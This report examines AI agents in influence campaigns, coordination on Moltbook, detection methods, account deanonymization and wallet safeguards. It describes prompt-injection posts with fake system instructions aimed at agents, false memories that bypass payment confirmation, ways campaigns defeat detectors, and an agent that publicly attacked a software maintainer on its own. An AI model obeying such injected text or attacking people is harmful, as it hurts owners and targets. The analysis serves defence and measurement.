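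### What Anthropic could see

An AI company sees what its customers ask a model to do, rather than the accounts and posts that Meta sees. Anthropic reports on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, fraud and hacking. The activity involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the company's most capable models, except in one case where someone illicitly copied a model's abilities.

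The influence cases DiResta takes from Anthropic's report involve planning and writing. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to write articles in bulk. A platform would have had trouble detecting either use, because a plan leaves no trace on social media and an article looks the same whether a model or an employee wrote it.

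These cases are less autonomous than the service Anthropic described in March 2025, in which Claude decided what each account should do. Campaigns haven't necessarily become less automated. Operators who want a model to run fake accounts may have moved to open models, as the officials who spoke to the Times suggest, and Anthropic would no longer see them. Anthropic may also have chosen different kinds of cases, since it selects the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical.

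### Signs of coordination on Moltbook

Moltbook offers far more data than any of these campaigns, because almost everything on it is public. The site works like Reddit, but people are supposed to post only through agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed its first nine days, from 28 January to 5 February 2026, using an archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that other researchers had collected without taking part in the site.

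To find agents that might share an operator, they looked for four signals:

- Different agents posted exactly the same text.
- Two agents were active at nearly the same times.
- Several names had the same beginning and ended in different numbers.
- An agent commented on its own posts.

Of the 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signals. The researchers conclude that nearly one in seven agents was part of a coordinated campaign. This overstates the evidence, because the signals vary greatly in strength.

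Replying to one's own post is the weakest signal, because it involves only one account and many people on Reddit do it to add a detail. In the study, 1,183 agents did this, so up to a third of the 3,734 agents may have had no other signal. Numbered names are good evidence in large groups, such as one family of 141 members whose names all began with "coalition_node_". But only 15 of the 301 groups had ten or more members, and two strangers could easily choose similar names for agents based on the same software.

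For timing, the researchers divided the nine days into ten-minute windows and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of agents:

similarity = windows in which both were active / windows in which at least one was active

The analysis flagged 160 pairs of agents with a similarity above 0.5. The highest value was 0.953, for two agents that were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute windows in which at least one of them was active. Nine days contain 1,296 such windows, so each agent was active in about 5% of them. Two unrelated agents active at random at that rate would have a similarity of only about 0.03. This pair almost certainly shared an operator or a schedule.

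The threshold works less well for very busy agents. If two unrelated agents are each active in 80% of the windows, both will be active in 64% and at least one in 96%, which gives a similarity of 0.67. They would count as coordinated just because they both post often.

Agents using 136 names posted the same short command 2,411 times, an average of about 18 times per name. It contained the name of a protocol, the instruction "mint" and the name of a token, CLAW. Zhang and colleagues call this the largest coordinated operation on the site and the clearest case of financial manipulation.

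The identical commands could have come from 136 unconnected owners, if everyone who wants the token has to post these exact words to claim it. But some of the most active posters also belonged to groups that the researchers had flagged for other reasons, so at least part of the activity probably came from operators with many agents. The messages persuaded hardly anyone, as their average score was 1.3.

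The study may also have missed some coordination. The researchers acknowledge that an operator who gave each agent a different name, schedule and style would have triggered none of the four signals. The true share of agents that worked together could therefore be higher or lower than 13.7%.

Scores on Moltbook are even harder to interpret than engagement elsewhere. The most popular post had 730,718 upvotes on a site with about 27,000 agents, or 27 votes for every agent. One user had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The researchers found that posts attacking or manipulating other agents scored six times as high as normal posts, and inferred that the site amplifies such content. But four posts with enormous scores account for more than half of the attack posts' total. Without those four, the ratio would be below three, and forged votes may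 explain part of the remaining difference.

### Harmful posts on Moltbook

In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) examined 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over a slightly longer period, up to 13 February. A language model first sorted the posts into harmless and harmful, then put the harmful ones into three categories. A post that fitted more than one category went into the most serious.

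| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic: insults, harassment or hatred | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative: false authority, urgency, fear or other pressure | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious: scams, theft of passwords or harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but without a category | 513 | 0.22% |
| Total | 41,793 | 18.28% |

Seven in ten of the harmful posts were in the manipulative category. Experts checked about 400 posts from all the categories and disagreed with the model's labels most often in this one. The company warns that the category may include too many posts, because agents often write about obedience, freedom and the future of humanity in dramatic language. The company doesn't report how often the experts and the model agreed, so readers can't correct the 18.28% figure for the model's mistakes.

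The 1.48% figure is much more reliable because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that the model had marked as malicious. Some told agents to download a new skill from an unknown server. Others offered free access to a powerful model through an address whose owner could read everything the agent sent. One asked other agents for their secret keys. If an OpenClaw agent can run commands on its owner's computer and answer messages in several apps, obeying such a post could have consequences well beyond Moltbook. 10a Labs measured how much of this material agents might encounter, but not how many obeyed it.

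A few people can also distort the percentages. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. Some called on agents to trade upvotes and declared "No more humans". Others hid fake system instructions that told any agent reading them to upvote and follow. If the model classed all 7,179 posts as harmful, excluding them would reduce the harmful share from 18.3% to 15.6%.

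### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Both studies found signs of people behind the agents. Zhang and colleagues noticed that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour. They take this as indirect evidence that people were using most of the agents interactively instead of leaving them to run. Owners who switch their computers off at night would produce the same pattern, even if their agents ran unattended during the day.

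According to 10a Labs, an agent's owner writes the text files that set its beliefs, manner and posting rules. People can also bypass the agent and post to the site through its programming interface. Moltbook introduced a test to keep people out after the flood of 31 January, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model. 10a Labs cites a separate analysis, which estimated that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts.

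A Moltbook post that calls for the end of humanity may come from an agent that drifted into the subject, an owner who told the agent to be outrageous, or a person typing the words, and readers can't tell which. This makes Moltbook poor evidence for claims that agents formed religions, governments or conspiracies by themselves. The uncertainty matters little for security, since a harmful command works equally well whoever wrote it.

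The agents also paid little attention to one another. Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions, 89% of comments answered the original post instead of another comment, and about half of all comments were exact copies of some template. Thousands of comments can appear on a site like this without any real discussion or any agent changing its mind.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

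An agent can put pressure on someone without people planning a campaign. In February 2026, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said nobody had told the agent to do so.

The case involves one agent and one target, but it shows how a dispute changes when an agent can use a second channel. Shambaugh could close the request on the code-hosting site, but he had no control over the blog. Anyone who searched for his name might find the attack without seeing the exchange that led to it.

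Only the operator can say what the agent's instructions were, and an operator who might face blame has a reason to describe the attack as spontaneous. An operator can also contribute to an attack in many ways without ordering it. One who writes a combative persona, gives the agent a blog and doesn't read what it publishes has made such a post more likely, even without mentioning Shambaugh or anyone else.

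### Changed opinions and missing disclosures

DiResta leaves open whether influence campaigns change public opinion, and the cases above don't resolve the question. Meta reports how many people followed the accounts, but not whether their opinions changed. The Iranian accounts' 79,400 followers are weak evidence of influence, because people who follow an account for its anti-Republican memes probably disliked the Republican Party already. Finding an effect would require a comparison with similar people who never saw the accounts, and nobody has published one for any of these campaigns. The persuasion trials tested long conversations between a model and a willing participant, so their results are a poor guide to the effect of a meme or an automated comment.

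Platforms know how many people saw a post, how long they viewed it, and whether the same people kept coming back, but Meta's case studies include none of this. They also omit how long most of the networks were active before Meta removed them. A table of removals doesn't show whether Meta deleted an account within a day or after a year.

Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, but not the operators who run open models on their own machines. Its records may also link activity to the wrong customer. In one of its hacking cases, a criminal used a stolen access key to an AI service for about three weeks, and the requests would have appeared to come from the victim.

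The two kinds of record would be more useful together, because an AI company could show which posts a model wrote and what the operator wanted, and a platform could show who saw them. Companies do sometimes combine what they know, as when Meta found the fake think tank after OpenAI had shared information about it. But they then publish a description of the network they removed, without the records an independent researcher would need to check how it worked or whom it reached. The reports also leave out campaigns that neither company noticed, which may be the ones that adapt best.

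## How cross-platform influence is measured

The follower counts in Meta's reports describe only part of what a campaign did. To find out what a multi-platform agent achieved, a researcher needs separate data on how many people saw its messages, whether its accounts worked together, whether anyone's beliefs changed and whether prices moved.

### Reach

Suppose a persona has an audience of 50,000 on X, 20,000 on Telegram and 10,000 on Discord, and everyone in these audiences sees its post about FROG. The audiences overlap: 12,000 people are on both X and Telegram, 6,000 on both X and Discord, and 5,000 on both Telegram and Discord. Each of these figures includes the 4,000 people who follow the persona on all three. The deduplicated reach is then:

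50,000 + 20,000 + 10,000 − 12,000 − 6,000 − 5,000 + 4,000 = 61,000

Each of the 4,000 people on all three platforms is included three times in the first three numbers and subtracted three times in the next three, so the formula has to add them back once. There are still 80,000 exposures, because 46,000 people see the post once, 11,000 twice and 4,000 three times.

Based only on the sizes of the three audiences, the combined reach is between 50,000 and 80,000 people. The overlaps between pairs of platforms would narrow this to between 58,000 and 62,000, but outsiders rarely know them. Each platform assigns its own user identifiers and has data only on its own users. Companies could compare phone numbers or email addresses, but they have little reason to share this data, and privacy law restricts sharing it.

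An operator could survey followers instead. If 96 of 400 randomly chosen X followers say they also use the Telegram channel, the estimated overlap is 24% of 50,000, or 12,000, give or take about 2,100. But the followers who answer are probably the keenest, and keen followers are more likely to join several channels. The survey would then overstate the overlap and understate the reach.

Reaction counts aren't directly comparable across platforms, because platforms report different reactions. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) compares engagement on X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election. Its engagement totals include views on Telegram but only likes, replies, quotes and retweets on X. A message that 300 people read without reacting therefore has an engagement of 300 on Telegram and zero on X.

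### Similarity networks

Researchers commonly look for accounts that work together by building a similarity network, which links accounts that behave unusually alike. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method. The researcher picks a behaviour that independent users would be unlikely to share, such as posting the same images or being active at the same moments. Software records which accounts did what, calculates how similar each pair is, and drops the weak links. The groups that remain connected are suspected of coordinating.

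One way to compare two accounts is the Jaccard similarity that Zhang and colleagues used on Moltbook, the share of their active time windows that they have in common. Suppose four accounts post about FROG during the same ten hours:

| Account | Hours in which it posted about FROG |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 8 |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 9 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 8, 9 |
| D | 2, 4, 7 |

A and B both posted in three of the five hours in which either posted, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. C has a similarity of 0.8 with each of them. D shares only hour 4 with the others, and its similarity with each is below 0.2. If the researcher keeps links above 0.5, A, B and C form a group and D is excluded. But if the price of FROG jumped in hours 1, 3 and 4, A, B and C may be unconnected accounts reacting to the same price changes.

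Pacheco and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to features that many accounts have in common. Some behaviours are also much harder to explain innocently. On Twitter, where users could change their account names, the researchers found 23 accounts that took the same name within five days. Another six accounts passed seven names among themselves. Some of the names supported Donald Trump and others opposed him, and the accounts appeared to be raising money from both sides.

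The length of the time window also affects which accounts look coordinated. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) linked accounts that reposted the same post within a given window, and tested windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 datasets from known influence campaigns. The shortest windows often produced groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts. For some campaigns, including one labelled Armenia, short windows rarely produced such groups. Longer windows found more of them but also brought in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content.

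The reported purity of the groups is inflated because it is based only on windows in which at least one group consisted mostly of campaign accounts. An investigator who doesn't yet know which accounts belong to a campaign can't exclude the other windows. The finding that no single window suits every campaign doesn't depend on this exclusion.

### What varied AI text does to detectors

An operator can use a language model to word the same claim differently for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects five kinds of detector. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran and added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels. A model wrote the campaign posts, which were about fictional events, and ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover.

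Each detector's score is its ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table leaves out a detector that looks for similar wording, whose scores fell more gradually.

| What the detector looks for | Score when the campaign is careless | Score when it adapts |
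|---|---|---|
| The same text within an hour | 1.00 when channels copy a post | 0.36–0.53 when each rewrites it |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 when posts share a link | No better than chance without one |
| Posts at the same moments | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Posts with similar meanings within six hours | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one a day and vague claims |

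Rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link take the operator almost no effort, and each change defeats one detector. Comparing the meanings of posts works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English. But the last score in the table overstates how well detection works. When the campaign posted once a day, an average of at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to it.

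Antonakaki and Ioannidis then found that catching 80% of a quiet campaign whose channels each wrote in their own voice would require flagging about 17% of innocent channels. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that means roughly 32 false flags for eight true ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small (there were eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates are unreliable. The rates probably differ because channels that relay the same agencies or official statements resemble a campaign.

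The researchers also ran the campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary posts too. Every detector failed there. The ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. If real users increasingly let models write for them, comparing the meanings of posts could become less useful on real platforms.

Behaviour may be harder to disguise than text. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares a bot detector based on content with one based on behaviour. When the researchers replaced the measurements of the bots' content with values typical of people, the content detector's score fell from 0.842 to 0.466. The behavioural detector's score was certain to stay at 0.981, because the test left behaviour unchanged. A more realistic rewriting of the text lowered the content detector's score by only 0.06.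 A fairer test of the behavioural detector would use an agent that varies its posting times and builds up a normal-looking history.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if coordination is rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are coordinated. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

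| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 coordinated accounts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 990,000 other accounts | 19,800 | 970,200 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flagged accounts, or 31%, are coordinated. The method catches 90% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags only 2% of uncoordinated ones, but there are 99 times as many uncoordinated accounts.

The platform can raise the detector's threshold. If the detector then caught half of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others, it would produce 5,000 true flags and 495 false ones. The flags would be accurate enough to act on, but 5,000 coordinated accounts would go undetected.

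A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Applying another test with the same error rates to the 28,800 flagged accounts would then leave 8,100 true flags and 396 false ones. But two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, accounts that automatically relay a news agency's reports post at the same times and use similar words, so a timing test and a wording test could easily both flag them by mistake.

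### Detection across platforms

Cinus and colleagues looked for coordination between platforms as well as within them. Their data from May and June 2024 covered about 178,000 accounts on X, 15,500 channels on Telegram, and 6,100 pages and groups on Facebook. They compared accounts across platforms only by the links each account shared, because a web address is the same everywhere, whereas a long Telegram message and a short X post are hard to compare even if they make the same point.

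Cinus and colleagues converted each account's links into a list of numbers, giving rare links more weight than common ones, and measured how similar the lists were. Most of the connections they found between platforms were between X and Telegram, and few involved Facebook. The accounts in the network often promoted partisan or conspiratorial sites, and some also linked to Russian state media, mainly the video service Ruptly. The researchers treat this as possible foreign interference, but linking to the same Russian media doesn't show who controlled the accounts.

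Searching for similar text easily turns up legitimate coordination. Within Facebook, this method flagged 16 accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. The accounts were coordinated, but a media company that posts the same stories on its own pages is not deceiving anyone.

Overall, the researchers flagged 1.49% of the Telegram channels, 0.43% of the accounts on X and 0.41% of those on Facebook. These percentages are not estimates of how common coordination is. When looking for similar text, the method flagged only accounts in the top 0.5% on a measure of how well connected they were, so the researchers' choice of threshold partly determined the result. The researchers also had no list of known coordinated accounts to check their flags against.

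Another approach is to find a group of accounts on one platform and trace its activity to other sites. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) starts with a similarity network of about 2,000 accounts. The researchers examined the profiles, posts and links of one tightly connected group and uncovered a campaign for the Republican presidential candidate across X, YouTube and other websites. This takes more manual work but doesn't require the same kind of data from every platform.

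If a persona posts differently worded messages without links, there is no matching text or link to compare between platforms. A multi-platform agent can easily post this way because its model already writes separately for each channel.

### Linking accounts with language models

Connecting a person's accounts on different platforms would give researchers the overlaps they need to calculate reach. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, show that language models can often do this from ordinary posts. Their method has four steps:

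1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the most similar candidates.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system estimates its confidence, so that the user can discard doubtful matches.

In one test, the researchers tried to find the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The correct matches were known because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. Before the test, the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

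These people had chosen to reveal who they were, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide. A harder test split Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller forums. At the same level of accuracy, the system matched only 2.8% of users. At a lower required accuracy of 90%, it matched 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48% of those with ten or more.

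Everyone in these tests had a matching account to find. In practice many people won't, and the base-rate problem returns. Let π be the share of people who have a matching account, *r* the share of those whom the system matches correctly, *w* the share whom it matches wrongly, and *f* the share of people without a matching account for whom it proposes one anyway. The share of proposed matches that are correct is:

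π*r* / (π*r* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose *r* is 45%, and *w* and *f* are both 0.5%. Then 99% of the proposed matches are correct if everyone has a matching account, but only 47% are correct if one person in a hundred has one.

Lermen and colleagues report that their system could find about 9% of the matchable people, with 90% of its proposals correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This claim needs more evidence. According to the formula, *f* would have to be at most about one in a million, but the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a match. A test of that size can't establish such a low error rate, even if the system makes no mistakes.

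Account linking is also better suited to exposing an agent's followers than the agent itself, because it relies on people mentioning the same job, town or hobby in different places. An operator can give twenty personas unrelated biographies, leaving no shared details to match. Followers who talk about their real lives are easier to link. The operator could use the method to connect a follower's accounts on X and Telegram even if the follower never mentions one on the other. The method would still not measure reach accurately, because it would miss followers who only read.

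The threat to privacy extends beyond agents. Lermen and colleagues mention governments looking for dissidents and criminals preparing personalised scams. In a separate experiment, they gave an AI agent web access and Hacker News users' profiles with the names removed. It correctly identified 226 of 338 people, at $1 to $4 per attempt. The agent also appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

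### Effects on beliefs

People choose which accounts to follow, so a campaign's followers may have held its views already. Random assignment solves this problem. A platform hides the campaign's posts from a randomly chosen holdout group and lets the others see them as usual. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so:

effect = average belief in the group that can see the posts − average belief in the holdout group

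The comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether or not they opened the app. Leaving out people who missed the posts would bring back the original problem, because keen users are less likely to miss them.

Detecting small effects requires large groups. Suppose 34% of 5,000 people who can see the posts believe the claim about FROG, compared with 33% of 5,000 in the holdout group. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so the one-point gap may be chance. With 50,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.6 points and the same gap would be convincing.

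An experiment on one platform can also underestimate the influence of an agent that posts on several. In the reach example, 14,000 of the persona's 50,000 followers on X (28%) also follow it on Telegram or Discord. If X hides the posts from half of its followers, 28% of that holdout group can still see the claim elsewhere. Suppose seeing the claim at least once raises belief by 5 points. Belief would rise by 5 points in the group that sees the posts on X and by 1.4 in the holdout group, so X would measure an effect of only 3.6 points. X couldn't correct this estimate without knowing the overlap.

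The operator could avoid the problem by randomly choosing, for each of many similar claims, whether to post it on every channel or on none. The difference between followers' belief in the posted claims and in the unposted ones would show the combined effect of all the channels. But few operators have any reason to publish such a test, and one that spread false claims to people who had not agreed to take part would raise the same objections as the Zurich experiment.

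The persuasion trials used random assignment, but nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on an agent with several public channels.

### IO Factory and simulated beliefs

A simulation can include every channel and use random assignment without misleading anyone. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026), one of the largest, simulates a social network in which AI operators run a campaign and AI "civilians" read and post. A manager program gives the operators private instructions. The campaign moves through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading its message and adapting. The simulation's developers include Daniel Schroeder and Meeyoung Cha, two of the experts who warned about AI swarms in *Science*.

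Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for each belief that the campaign tries to change. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive the post is, which way it points and how confident the model is in that reading. A formula then moves the civilian's number by:

persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's weight × repetition × learning rate × direction × confidence

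If the values are 0.5, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.1, +1 and 0.9, the belief rises by 0.018. Had the researchers set the learning rate to 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would have risen by 0.036.

The main experiments had 10,000 civilians. Olejnik and colleagues ran each one 13 times with 1,000 operators and 13 times without any, and compared how far the average belief moved:

| Goal of the campaign | Extra movement towards the goal, on the 0–10 scale |
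|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 |

All three differences are statistically significant, meaning they were consistent enough across runs that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they only show how the program behaves. The researchers decided in advance that persuasive posts from trusted sources change beliefs, and by how much, so a campaign that produces many such posts will change the simulated civilians' beliefs. Adding runs or civilians would show the effects of these assumptions more precisely, but it would not test whether they are true. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real persuasion.

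The largest run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but its purpose was to show that the software could handle that many. The findings about beliefs come from the smaller runs.

IO Factory is more useful for testing ways of measuring influence, because the researchers can trace each change in a belief to the post that caused it. The simulated civilians' support for eating insects and trust in Russia rose by almost the same amount, but at the end they wrote about Russia nearly three times as often. At least in this simulation, the number of posts on a topic was a poor guide to how far beliefs had moved.

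Other simulations have the same limitation. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that adding 80 opposing AI agents raised the share against capitalism by 33.2% and the share against abortion by 12.5% in a population that also consisted of language models.

### Effects on prices

Prices are easier to measure than beliefs because an on-chain market records every trade. Finding out what a post did to a price is still hard, since the price might have moved anyway. An event study estimates how much of the movement was unusual:

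abnormal return = R − (α + β × R*ₘ*)

R is the token's return over a chosen period around the post, and Rₘ is the market's return. α is the token's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the token normally responds to the market. Analysts estimate both α and β from a period before the post.

Suppose FROG rises by 12% on the day the agent posts about it, while the market for similar tokens rises by 2%. With β at 1.5 and α at zero, the expected return is 3%:

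12% − 1.5 × 2% = 9%

Whether a 9% abnormal return is remarkable depends on how much the token's price normally moves. If FROG often moves by 8% in a day for no apparent reason, a single abnormal return of 9% could easily be chance. An average of 9% over 40 separate posts would be much stronger evidence, because random movements would mostly cancel out and the typical error of the average would be only about 1.3%. The posts have to be on different days, because a daily return can't show which post mattered when an account posts every hour, as aixbt does.

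Even a large and consistent abnormal return doesn't prove that the posts caused it. The agent may choose tokens that are already rising, or react to the same news as everyone else. Its operator may buy just before the post appears. The abnormal return also depends on the benchmark. If tokens connected with AI agents rose by 8% that day and FROG normally moves one for one with them, the abnormal return is 4% instead of 9%.

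Measuring price changes over shorter periods makes it easier to distinguish the effect of a post from a slow trend. If the price had been steady for an hour and jumped within a minute of the agent's post, a slow trend would be an unlikely explanation. But a news story could have appeared in the same minute, or trading programs could have reacted to the agent's purchase instead of the post.

The ledger also shows how little buying may have caused a price jump. In the $100,000 FROG pool from the earlier example, purchases of about $5,800 would raise the price by 12%. If one wallet made all of them, the rise is not evidence that the post influenced thousands of followers. An analyst who could match the buyers' wallets to people who had read the post would have much better evidence of its influence. Protos' *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media* suggests that account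 linking could help identify wallet owners. But Lermen and colleagues matched profiles full of text, and a list of transactions contains far fewer clues unless the owner has posted the address somewhere.

A randomized test would again be best. The agent could pick pairs of similar tokens, toss a coin to decide which one to mention, and compare their returns. News and market trends would then be equally likely to favour either token. The test would be sound only if nobody traded on the result of the toss before the post appeared.

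### Access to data

Nearly all of these methods depend on data that outside researchers could lose access to at any time. Cinus and colleagues collected their Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, a tool Meta has since shut down, so nobody can repeat that part of the study in the same way. Telegram's official interface still lets researchers download public channels, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis used it to collect more than a million messages. But Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes, so researchers lack real campaigns to test their detectors on.

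Influence is harder to measure in private messages and groups. A persona may make its most persuasive arguments in direct messages or in a closed Telegram group. Researchers can join some groups, but the members may not expect anyone to study them. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, even the platform can't read them.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data. It covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are among them. Article 40 offers two routes:

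- For public data, such as posts and the number of likes, researchers apply to the platform itself. They don't have to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.
- For data that isn't public, such as records of what individual users saw, researchers need approval from a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. They must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge.

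The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. If the regulator decides that a project qualifies, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. On both routes, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, so a project on a small pump-and-dump scheme might not qualify.

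Platforms may not cooperate even when researchers have a legal right to their data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Easier access to data also makes accounts easier to link. Lermen and colleagues therefore recommend limits on automated collection and bulk downloads, but these would also hinder independent researchers looking for campaigns. Approved access in a secure environment is a reasonable compromise for data about individuals, though it is slower and excludes most journalists.

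Article 40 also provides data access one platform at a time. A researcher might obtain exposure records from X but have no right to any from a smaller service where the same persona is active. To calculate reach across two large platforms, the researcher would have to match users between their records, and a regulator might reject that matching as too intrusive. The operator of an elizaOS agent already has messages from every channel in one database, but Article 40 applies to platforms, not to the people who run accounts on them.

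## Limits built into the agent

An operator who keeps messages from every channel in one database can also limit what the agent may remember, spend and publish on each channel. The operator can write these limits into the prompt or into code that checks the actions the model chooses. Limits in the prompt are weaker, because an attacker who fools the model can also fool it about the limits.

In the CrAIBench tests by Patlan and colleagues, false memories often succeeded even when the prompt required the user's confirmation before any transaction. One injection described a vote as "Pre-approved, confirmation not required". With the smaller Qwen model, security prompts stopped only about 30% of memory attacks, far fewer than fine-tuning did. If code refuses to sign a payment until the owner presses a button in another app, false memories in the model don't affect that check.

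OpenClaw makes the same distinction in its security guide. It calls instructions in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to restrict its tools so that manipulation does little damage.

### Memory, labels and read-only access

If each channel has its own memory, a false record from Discord never enters the model's input on X. In the earlier example of three channels with different weaknesses, using separate agents cut the chance of losing money from 38% to 2%. But separation doesn't prevent attacks within one channel.

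Keeping conversations on different platforms separate makes the persona seem forgetful. A follower who explained a problem on Discord has to explain it again on Telegram, and may get a different answer. An operator can reduce this problem by using the same character file and operator-written list of facts on every platform, without sharing the conversations.

Keeping memories separate also doesn't separate people's permissions. OpenClaw warns that if several people can message one agent with tools, each of them can direct it to use the same permissions. A stranger on Discord who can't influence the agent's Telegram memory may still be able to ask it to spend from the shared wallet.

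An operator can keep a single memory but restrict how the agent uses it by labelling each stored item with who wrote it. For example, code could give the trading action only items from the owner and a chosen price service. An elizaOS runtime labels messages this way, but not the facts it extracts from them. If a summary combines the owner's words with a stranger's, it should keep the stranger's label. Otherwise, anyone could make a claim look trustworthy by getting the agent to summarise it. These restrictions also make the agent less responsive, because an agent that ignores strangers when it trades will ignore a follower's true warning as well as a false rumour.

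Some jobs don't require write access. For example, an agent that reports a wallet's balance needs only the public key. Patlan and colleagues suggest limiting a wallet plugin to receiving money and checking balances, but note that this would be impractical for people who want an agent to trade.

OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends using a separate "reader" agent, which has either no tools or read-only tools, to summarise web pages and other untrusted text for the main agent. An attacker can't make the reader send a payment, but can still get a lie into its summary. For example, a reader that accurately summarises the FROG rumour still passes it on to the trading agent.

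### Approved addresses and spending caps

According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give access to a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised. A wallet's private key is an extreme example, because the blockchain accepts any valid payment that the key signs. The operator therefore has to put limits between the model and the key.

One such limit is a list of approved payment addresses. It would have blocked the payment in the attack from Discord to X, unless the attacker's address was on the list. Patlan and colleagues propose this limit but did not test it. They note that it would inconvenience anyone who often pays new people, and that an attacker who can edit the list can get around it. The list also can't prevent a bad trade, in which the agent sends money to an approved exchange and receives a worthless token.

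Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, offers address lists and spending caps for agent wallets. An operator can cap each payment and the daily, weekly and monthly totals. The default cap is 100 USDC a month. Circle checks payment requests on its own systems, so fooling the model doesn't raise the cap. Changing a cap requires a code that Circle sends by email, which protects the wallet only if the agent can't read that inbox.

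These caps count only USDC and Circle's euro stablecoin, so a cap like this would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift of LOBSTAR tokens. Circle also checks only requests that pass through it. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a wallet can grant another address an allowance, which is permission to withdraw up to a set amount later. Circle counts a new allowance in full against the cap when the agent requests it, but the holder of an existing allowance can withdraw without going through Circle.

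### A $100,000 wallet with a $2,000 daily cap

Suppose a wallet holds $100,000, the agent can spend at most $2,000 a day, and nobody notices a theft for three days. The most that the thief can take is:

daily cap × days before someone notices = $2,000 × 3 = $6,000

Without the cap, the thief could take all $100,000 in one transaction. aixbt lost roughly that much in March 2025.

If the wallet's daily cap resets at midnight, a theft that begins late on Monday and lasts 72 hours falls on four calendar days, so the thief could take $8,000. A cap on any 24-hour period avoids this. Even so, a thief could take $60,000 under the daily cap if nobody noticed for a month. Adding a weekly cap of $5,000 would reduce this to $24,000, if the weeks run from the first theft.

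The calculation assumes that the cap covers every asset and every trade, and that the thief can't raise it. If the cap is only in the agent's own code, a thief who copies the private key can ignore it by signing payments with other software. The cap also restricts honest use, because the agent would need ten days to invest $20,000.

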